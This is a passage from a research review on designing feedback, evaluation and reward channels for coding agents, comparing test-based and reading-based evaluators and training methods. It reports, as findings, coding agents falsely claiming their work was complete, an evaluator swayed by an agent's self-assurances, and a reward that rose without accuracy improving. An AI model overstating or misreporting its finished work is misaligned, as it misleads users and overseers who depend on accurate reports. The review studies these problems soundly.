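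The scores for a single submission are even harder to compare because each condition had a different stopping rule. On the hard problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.8 with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis, 20.5 with the official judge's feedback and 21.8 with its previous code only. With Arbiter, the model could revise up to eight times and submit the first version that Arbiter accepted. With the official judge, it submitted its first revision, because each further message from the judge would have required another submission. With previous code only, it submitted the eighth revision. The 12.3-point lead over the official judge therefore reflects extra revisions as well as better feedback.

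That is still a practical advantage when submissions are scarce. Deng and colleagues tested it on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B's expected score was 385.5 out of 600 with Arbiter and 334.6 with the official judge's feedback. The gold medal threshold was 361.1. But the Arbiter runs began with at least 50 programs per problem, while the official-judge runs began with ten and spent submissions on feedback, so we can't tell from the 51-point difference which feedback was more informative.

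### Critiques written with and without test results

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison missing from the Arbiter study. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, now well behind current models, critiqued the same kind of program with and without test results. The problems came from CodeContests, and the model revised its program once after each kind of feedback.

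| Feedback | Solved after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 7.9% | – | – |
| Test results alone | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| The model's critique, without test results | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| The model's critique, with test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's critique, without test results | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Trained critic, without test results | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

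Access to test results raised the score from 8.4% to 11.8%. About half of this gain came from repairing more programs and half from no longer breaking correct ones. This is fairly direct evidence that execution makes a critique more useful, although the evaluator was given the benchmark's tests and didn't have to write its own.

The results only partly support Xie and colleagues' further conclusion that raw test results are an inefficient form of feedback. The critique based on those results scored 2.8 points higher, but 1.3 points of that gap arose because the model broke some correct programs after reading the raw results. An agent that stopped when its tests passed would have avoided most of that loss. The remaining 1.5 points came from extra repairs, equivalent to two to three of the 165 problems.

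Xie and colleagues then trained a critic by rewarding it when the revised program passed its tests. This critic received no test results when used, but its critiques worked as well as those written with test results. Running code during training can apparently provide some of the benefit of running it during feedback.

The improvement over the first attempt is less certain than the differences between critiques, because the model sampled its first programs with some randomness but always chose the most likely next token when revising, and it was never tested revising without feedback. The trained critic's advantage varied by benchmark. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, the trained critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%, but on LiveCodeBench GPT-4o scored 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained Qwen critic.

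Test results also didn't help every critic, since a small critic can still misread the cause of a failure. In a smaller experiment before any training, a 7B critic with test results didn't help a 32B model solve more problems, while a 32B critic helped it solve 50% more.

### Combining tests with a model that reads

Choosing among several programs requires only the evaluator's verdicts, not its diagnoses, and Arbiter's verdicts worked well for this. When Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, choosing one at random solved 66.2% of the problems. Choosing the program that Arbiter accepted most often over eight reviews solved 84.6%, close to the 86.3% possible with perfect selection. The best published method had reached 73.7%, but on a different pool of programs and with a different amount of computation.

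Selection is harder for real software, where an evaluator may not know how to test the required behaviour. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Jain and colleagues who tested judges on student programs) compared two kinds of evaluator on SWE-bench Verified. An agent wrote 26 patches for each bug. One evaluator ran the project's existing tests and new ones written by a testing agent. The other read the patch and the log of how the agent produced it, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

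| Selection method | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Reading | 42.8% |
| Reading and existing tests only | 47.4% |
| Reading and all tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

The combined method first keeps the patches with the highest reading scores. Among those that do best on the existing tests, it then ranks each patch by

$$s = s_{\text{tests}} + s_{\text{reading}}$$

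where the first term is the number of new tests passed and the second is a probability between 0 and 1. The reading score can't outweigh a whole test, so in this step it only breaks ties. If two patches each pass seven tests and have reading scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the method chooses the first.

Ties matter because the new tests often failed to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct solution. For a small share of bugs, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. Removing patches with low reading scores first leaves fewer incorrect patches that such tests could rank too high. Jain and colleagues found that this filtering raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

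The reading evaluator had a different weakness. Jain and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on the agent's stated thoughts. In one case, it gave a high score to an incorrect patch while attending most to passages where the agent said its fix worked. But their own comparison suggests a smaller effect. Removing the thoughts from the log lowered the share of bugs resolved from 42.8% to 41.4%, while removing the whole log lowered it to 37.6%. The rest of the log contains the agent's actions and tool output, including the results of any tests it ran, so an "execution-free" evaluator can still read execution results even though it runs no code.

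### Scores without running tests

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) improved the reading approach enough to beat several test-based methods. They trained a model on about 100,000 agent logs, which they labelled as successes or failures by running the benchmark's tests. The model then chose among 32 patches for each bug in SWE-bench Verified.

| Evaluator | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
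|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless (tests) | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE (tests) | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE (reading) | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM (reading) | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The comparison is between particular systems, so it doesn't show that reading is better than testing. DeepSWE's two evaluators were within 1.5 points of each other. Much of SWE-RM's advantage probably came from more training data and its ability to read longer logs. In a separate check with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the logs, and selection reached 67.4%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%.

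Shum and colleagues also found that an evaluator can improve selection without giving scores that are useful for training. Two early versions of their evaluator improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used each version's scores as the reward for training a coding agent, one led to steady improvement and the other made the training collapse.

The successful version was better at giving correct patches higher scores than incorrect ones across the whole range. Its scores were also better calibrated. When an evaluator is well calibrated, about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 are correct. The two versions differed in both respects and in their training data, so the experiment can't show how much calibration alone mattered.

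The final SWE-RM worked best alongside tests. Agents trained on test results alone resolved 51.8% of the bugs, and agents trained on test results plus SWE-RM's score resolved 54.8%, a difference of about 15 bugs out of 500. The study did not test giving an agent the score as feedback on its program. A calibrated score could help an agent decide whether to keep revising, but a number such as 0.3 would not identify the fault.

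## How should feedback channels for coding agents be designed?

A score of 0.3 or a description of a program's output can be accurate and still give an agent no information it can act on. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied an agent whose human evaluator saw only rendered images, not the code.

### What the evaluator can see

The agent had to build scenes in Blender, a 3D modelling program that scripts can control. Each scene needed a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. The agent started with no ready-made functions and built a library over several cycles. In each cycle, a coding agent wrote scripts, an execution agent ran them and rendered the scene, and a person commented on the image. A review agent then added validated functions to the library. A run succeeded only if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't overlap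 another.

| Group | What the task description added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the goals for the scene | 0 of 10 runs succeeded |
| B | Numerical limits and size ranges | 0 of 10 |
| C | Algorithms to use, including one for detecting collisions | 0 of 10 |
| D | An instruction to leave the ground out of collision checks | Success within three cycles in all 3 tests |

Three consecutive runs in group C show what went wrong. The agent first checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every possible position touched the ground, so the search timed out before the agent had placed the trees and cars. After the evaluator reported the missing objects, the agent rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the checks, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, and the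 search timed out again.

Both comments were accurate, but a failed import could also leave a tree missing, and the image would look the same. The fault was in the code and showed up as a timeout during execution, while the evaluator received only the final image.

Wang and Wang conclude that the main obstacle was the missing information, since the agent could write the necessary functions. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Group D's instruction contained the fix itself, so the result shows that the agent could apply a correct diagnosis, but not that the evaluator would have reached one with a better view. Group C's task description also told the agent to check "all mesh objects in the scene", which made the fault more likely. Groups A to C stopped after two cycles, while group D could take three. One person judged every scene, and all the models came from the Claude family.

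An evaluator should still see the task, the current program and a log of what happened when it ran, including timeouts and retries. Wang and Wang propose such summaries but didn't test them. The best support comes from Xie and colleagues, whose untrained critic stopped breaking correct programs once it could read test results. Reading all this takes more of the evaluator's time, which the image-only design was meant to save.

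An evaluator should not see reference solutions or hidden tests, because its comments to the agent can leak them. It is less clear whether it should see the agent's own account of its work. An agent's confidence can sway an evaluator, but the evaluator in *R2E-Gym* chose slightly worse patches when it could not see the agent's stated thoughts.

### Facts, causes and verdicts in separate fields

Feedback should separate what a tool observed, what someone thinks caused it, and whether the program meets the requirement. Models can get one of these right and another wrong. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), two models read records of test runs and reported the results. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of the 128 assigned outputs misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the tests had covered. In another experiment, one model reported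 the facts correctly in 40 of 50 replies but gave the right verdict in only 32.

The verdict field also needs a third value, "unknown", for tests that never started. In one of Gao's cases, a model working on a bug in pytest deleted a return value from a neighbouring function that pytest uses at startup, so all four checks crashed before they began. When Gao restored the return value, the check for the original bug failed and the other three passed. If the crashes had been reported as four failures, the agent would have looked for three faults that didn't exist.

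Each field should also name its source, so that a reviewer's guess doesn't look like a tool's finding. There is little evidence that labels improve repair. Dai and colleagues tested a mixed message that marked the source of each part, and it had the highest average repair rate, but they didn't test the same text without the markers. Ray and Goyal found almost no difference in games won between labelled fields and prose, although the labelled version needed fewer model calls (130 against 147 for Qwen, and 149 against 161 for Llama). Nobody seems to have tested whether agents trust a claim more or less when they know its source. Labels are easy to add, though, and a program that decides when to stop can read them without interpreting prose.

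### Who may declare the work finished

An agent's claim that it has finished deserves less trust than its admission that it hasn't. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build or modify other agents, compares their final reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In a session of ordinary use from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an agent declared all ten tasks complete, and the user's next message reported a missing database column.

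Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to score intermediate patches from recorded agent runs. When asked whether to submit after its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit only 6% to 7% of the time, although 61% to 72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. A fresh copy of the model acting as judge saved 14.0% of the cost. A rule that stopped after the same patch had passed twice saved 20.8% on the same runs.

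That rule relied on the agent's own tests, which are weak evidence. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's tests had passed. In a replication on 386 new runs, the rule saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of bugs resolved by 1.0 point, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Yang and colleagues write the change in that share as

$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta$$

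where r is the share of runs the rule stops, u the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later, and δ the average net gain from those changes. With the SWE-agent software, Qwen3.6 would have changed 40% of the stopped patches, and the rule cost 2.8 points. With the simpler mini-SWE-agent, it would have changed 10%, and the rule cost 0.3. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised its score by 0.9 points.

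The safest arrangement is probably to let the agent propose that it has finished and have a test gate decide. A test gate is a program that runs fixed checks on the final version. The agent should also be able to answer "unverified". One completion message in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows this answer and tells the agent to run what it changed and read the output. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) usefully counts running a test or inspecting the finished file as verification, but not stating that the work "looks correct".

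A wrong test in a gate can block correct work indefinitely, so the agent needs a way to dispute the test or submit anyway with the failure recorded. The repair agent in *ExecCritic* could submit a patch that still failed. Yang and colleagues didn't include a gate with independently written tests, so their comparison doesn't measure how much better such a gate would be.

### When to send only a verdict

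A bare verdict is enough for choosing among finished programs, and often enough for fixing easy faults. It is safer than details from a test that may be wrong, because in the study by Chen, Tao and colleagues, false details did more damage than false verdicts. When the tests are reliable, there is little reason to withhold the details. On the 178 real bugs in FeedbackEval, test output beat the bare verdict by an average of 5.6 points after one round of repair and 7.4 after three.

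Advice is harder to justify when the evaluator has no evidence. Overall, advice from the simulated reviewer without a reference solution produced worse results than a bare verdict. On the real bugs, the two tied in the single-round experiment (43.4% and 43.5%), but in the three-round experiment the advice trailed by about 5 points after the first round and 6 after the third. Neither result is very dependable, because GPT-4o repaired 41.6% of these bugs with the advice in the single-round experiment and 31.0% in the first round of the three-round experiment.

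A feedback channel could withhold a reviewer's advice until the reviewer names an input that makes the program fail and a tool confirms the failure. In their audit of Arbiter, Deng and colleagues found that diagnoses were more likely to be correct when the accompanying counterexample worked. But this filter would also discard good advice. GPT-5.5 judged programs better by reading them than Arbiter did by running them, and no failing input can show that code is unreadable. Nobody seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered advice on the same programs.

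### When a test and a reviewer disagree

A passing test shouldn't automatically overrule a reviewer. One of Gao's cases involves a Django class that passes text to an output stream. Calling its flush() method should push out any text still waiting, but the method had no effect. One model's patch made write() flush the stream every time, but flush() still did nothing. The official test writes, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether the stream was flushed at any point, so the extra flushes from write() were enough to pass it.

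A reviewer would have been right to object that flush() still did nothing after the patch. Gao confirmed this by clearing the record of earlier flushes before calling the method. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs that support writing but not flushing.

The agent should therefore see both claims and what each source checked, then run a test that could show which is right. Here the message could be: "The stream was flushed at least once. The reviewer objects that flush() has no effect. Clear the record after write(), call flush() and check again." If a test fails but the reviewer approves the code, the agent should first compare the test's expected value with the task description. No experiment has tested this way of presenting a disagreement. It requires at least one more test, which could also be wrong.

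Bui's results suggest having the agent record its own judgment and evidence before it reads the reviewer's. This reduced mistaken reversals when users complained without evidence, but Bui didn't test it on conflicts between a reviewer and a failing test.

### How much to send to weaker models

Dai and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble using long, mixed feedback. The scores below are for the real bugs after three rounds. "Expert advice" comes from the reviewer with the reference solution, and the mixed message combines this advice with test output, pylint's report and the bare verdict.

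| Model | Expert advice | Mixed message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 80.6% | +2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68.4% | 70.5% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 62.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% | 53.1% | −1.7 |
| GLM-4 | 70.8% | 67.3% | −3.5 |

The two models with the highest overall averages did better with the extra text, and the other three did worse. This fits the suggestion, but each difference is only three to six bugs.

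Removing old programs from the prompt may also help. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the execution output from a failed attempt, plus a correct program if the model had found one in another attempt. When they also included the failed program, the share of new attempts that produced the same output as before rose from 10.1% to 30.0%, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 39.3%. In longer conversations, keeping the old feedback but dropping the old attempts also worked better than keeping both.

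A weaker model should probably get one confirmed failing case at a time, without a history of failed attempts, though no experiment has tested this combination. This could take more rounds when a program has several faults. An agent editing a large project still needs the current code, so only the older versions can be left out.

### Observation and reward

So far, feedback has been an observation, text that the model reads before its next attempt. A test result can also serve as a reward, a number that a training program uses to adjust the model's weights without the model having to read it. If the median function returns 3 instead of 2.5, the agent can receive "expected 2.5, got 3" in its prompt while the training program records a 0. Gehring and colleagues used test results in both ways in RLEF.

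A common training method called GRPO samples several programs for the same problem and compares their rewards. In the version that Hübotter and colleagues use, program i gets the score

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where r_i is its reward and r̄ the group's average. If two of eight programs pass, each of those two gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training then makes the passing programs more likely. Every token in a program gets the same score, so a correct first line in a failing program counts against the model as much as the faulty line does. If all eight programs fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

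A misleading reward can do more harm than a misleading observation, because it can change how the model behaves on every later task instead of spoiling only the current one. For example, Arbiter's verdict-only reward rose, but its verdicts did not become much more accurate. Some of the tests used to compute a reward should therefore stay hidden from the agent, as they do in benchmarks.

Observations and rewards can also interact badly. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes an agent that controls a simulated robot by writing code. Error messages stayed in its prompt, and runs that eventually succeeded earned a reward despite repeated errors. During training, the share of episodes with runtime errors rose from under 5% to between 63% and 69%. Training appeared, from the transcripts, to reinforce the error-filled histories along with the successes. The share fell to 14% after changes that included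 cutting off runs stuck in a loop of four errors.

### Learning from the text of an error

Hübotter and colleagues wanted training to use the error text as well as the pass-or-fail result. In their method, SDPO, the model writes a program and a tool runs it. A copy of the model then reads the feedback and reassesses each token of the program without writing a new one. The score for a possible next token ŷ is

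$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log\frac{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π is the probability the model gives to the token, x the task, f the feedback and y_{<t} the program up to that point. Suppose the model gave a faulty token a probability of 60% before reading "expected 2.5, got 3" and 15% afterwards. The score is log 0.25, or about −1.4, so training makes that token less likely. This works even if every attempt failed.

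On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. But the error text was only part of the feedback in SDPO, because the copy of the model could also read a correct program from another attempt at the same problem, if there was one. Hübotter and colleagues tested the parts separately in shorter training runs.

| What the copy read | Accuracy after training |
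|---|---|
| Execution output | 39.9% |
| A correct program from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 44.5% |

The execution output added 5.7 points to what the correct programs achieved alone. The paper also proposes learning from an LLM judge's comments, but its coding experiments used only execution output, not written judgments. SDPO had a small advantage with small models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

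The larger flaw is that the model was evaluated on its training problems, although with additional tests. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, after 200 training steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
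|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The models trained with SDPO learned to solve the training problems but didn't get better at new ones. Until someone shows otherwise, a pass-or-fail reward looks like the safer choice for training a general coding agent.

Learning one problem well is useful when that problem is the whole task. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on single hard problems while it tried to solve them. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for fresh samples and 35.6% when the feedback stayed in the prompt. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, which may explain part of that method's lower rate. The comparison excluded problems that none of the three methods solved.

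As a compromise, *I-SDPO* (2026) suggests learning from text while every attempt fails and switching to rewards once some succeed. This combination did better than either method alone on science questions, but the experiments didn't include code.

### A feedback record for the median function

Suppose the median function from the start of the report fails its tests and a reviewer has read it. An unstructured message might look like this:

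```
Tests FAILED: AssertionError.
Reviewer: This is wrong. The sorting looks unreliable and the
function should accept None. Even-length lists may be a problem.
Please fix the code and confirm when it is complete.
```

The choices above would turn it into this:

```
OBSERVED (test runner, program version 1)
  median([1, 3, 5])      returned 3
  median([10, 1, 3, 2])  returned 3
  median([])             raised IndexError at line 3

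EXPECTED (task description)
  3; 2.5; StatisticsError

VERDICT (test gate)
  PASS; FAIL; FAIL

POSSIBLE CAUSE (reviewer, read the code only)
  Even-length lists need a separate case.
  Consistent with the second result.

STATUS (test gate)
  Not finished. You may dispute an expected value
  by citing the task description.
```

The input [10, 1, 3, 2] rules out two plausible but wrong repairs. Returning the mean would give 4, and averaging the two middle values without sorting would give 2. The record omits the reviewer's remarks about sorting and None because no failing input supports them. If a test had wrongly expected 2, the agent could dispute it.

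A weaker model could receive only the even-length failure first and the empty-list failure in the next round. If this run were part of training, the reward would be 0 because two checks failed.

The record takes more work to produce than the original message, since someone has to supply correct expected values and track sources. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The returned and expected values have the most support, while the source labels, the filtered advice and the right to dispute a test are reasonable guesses.
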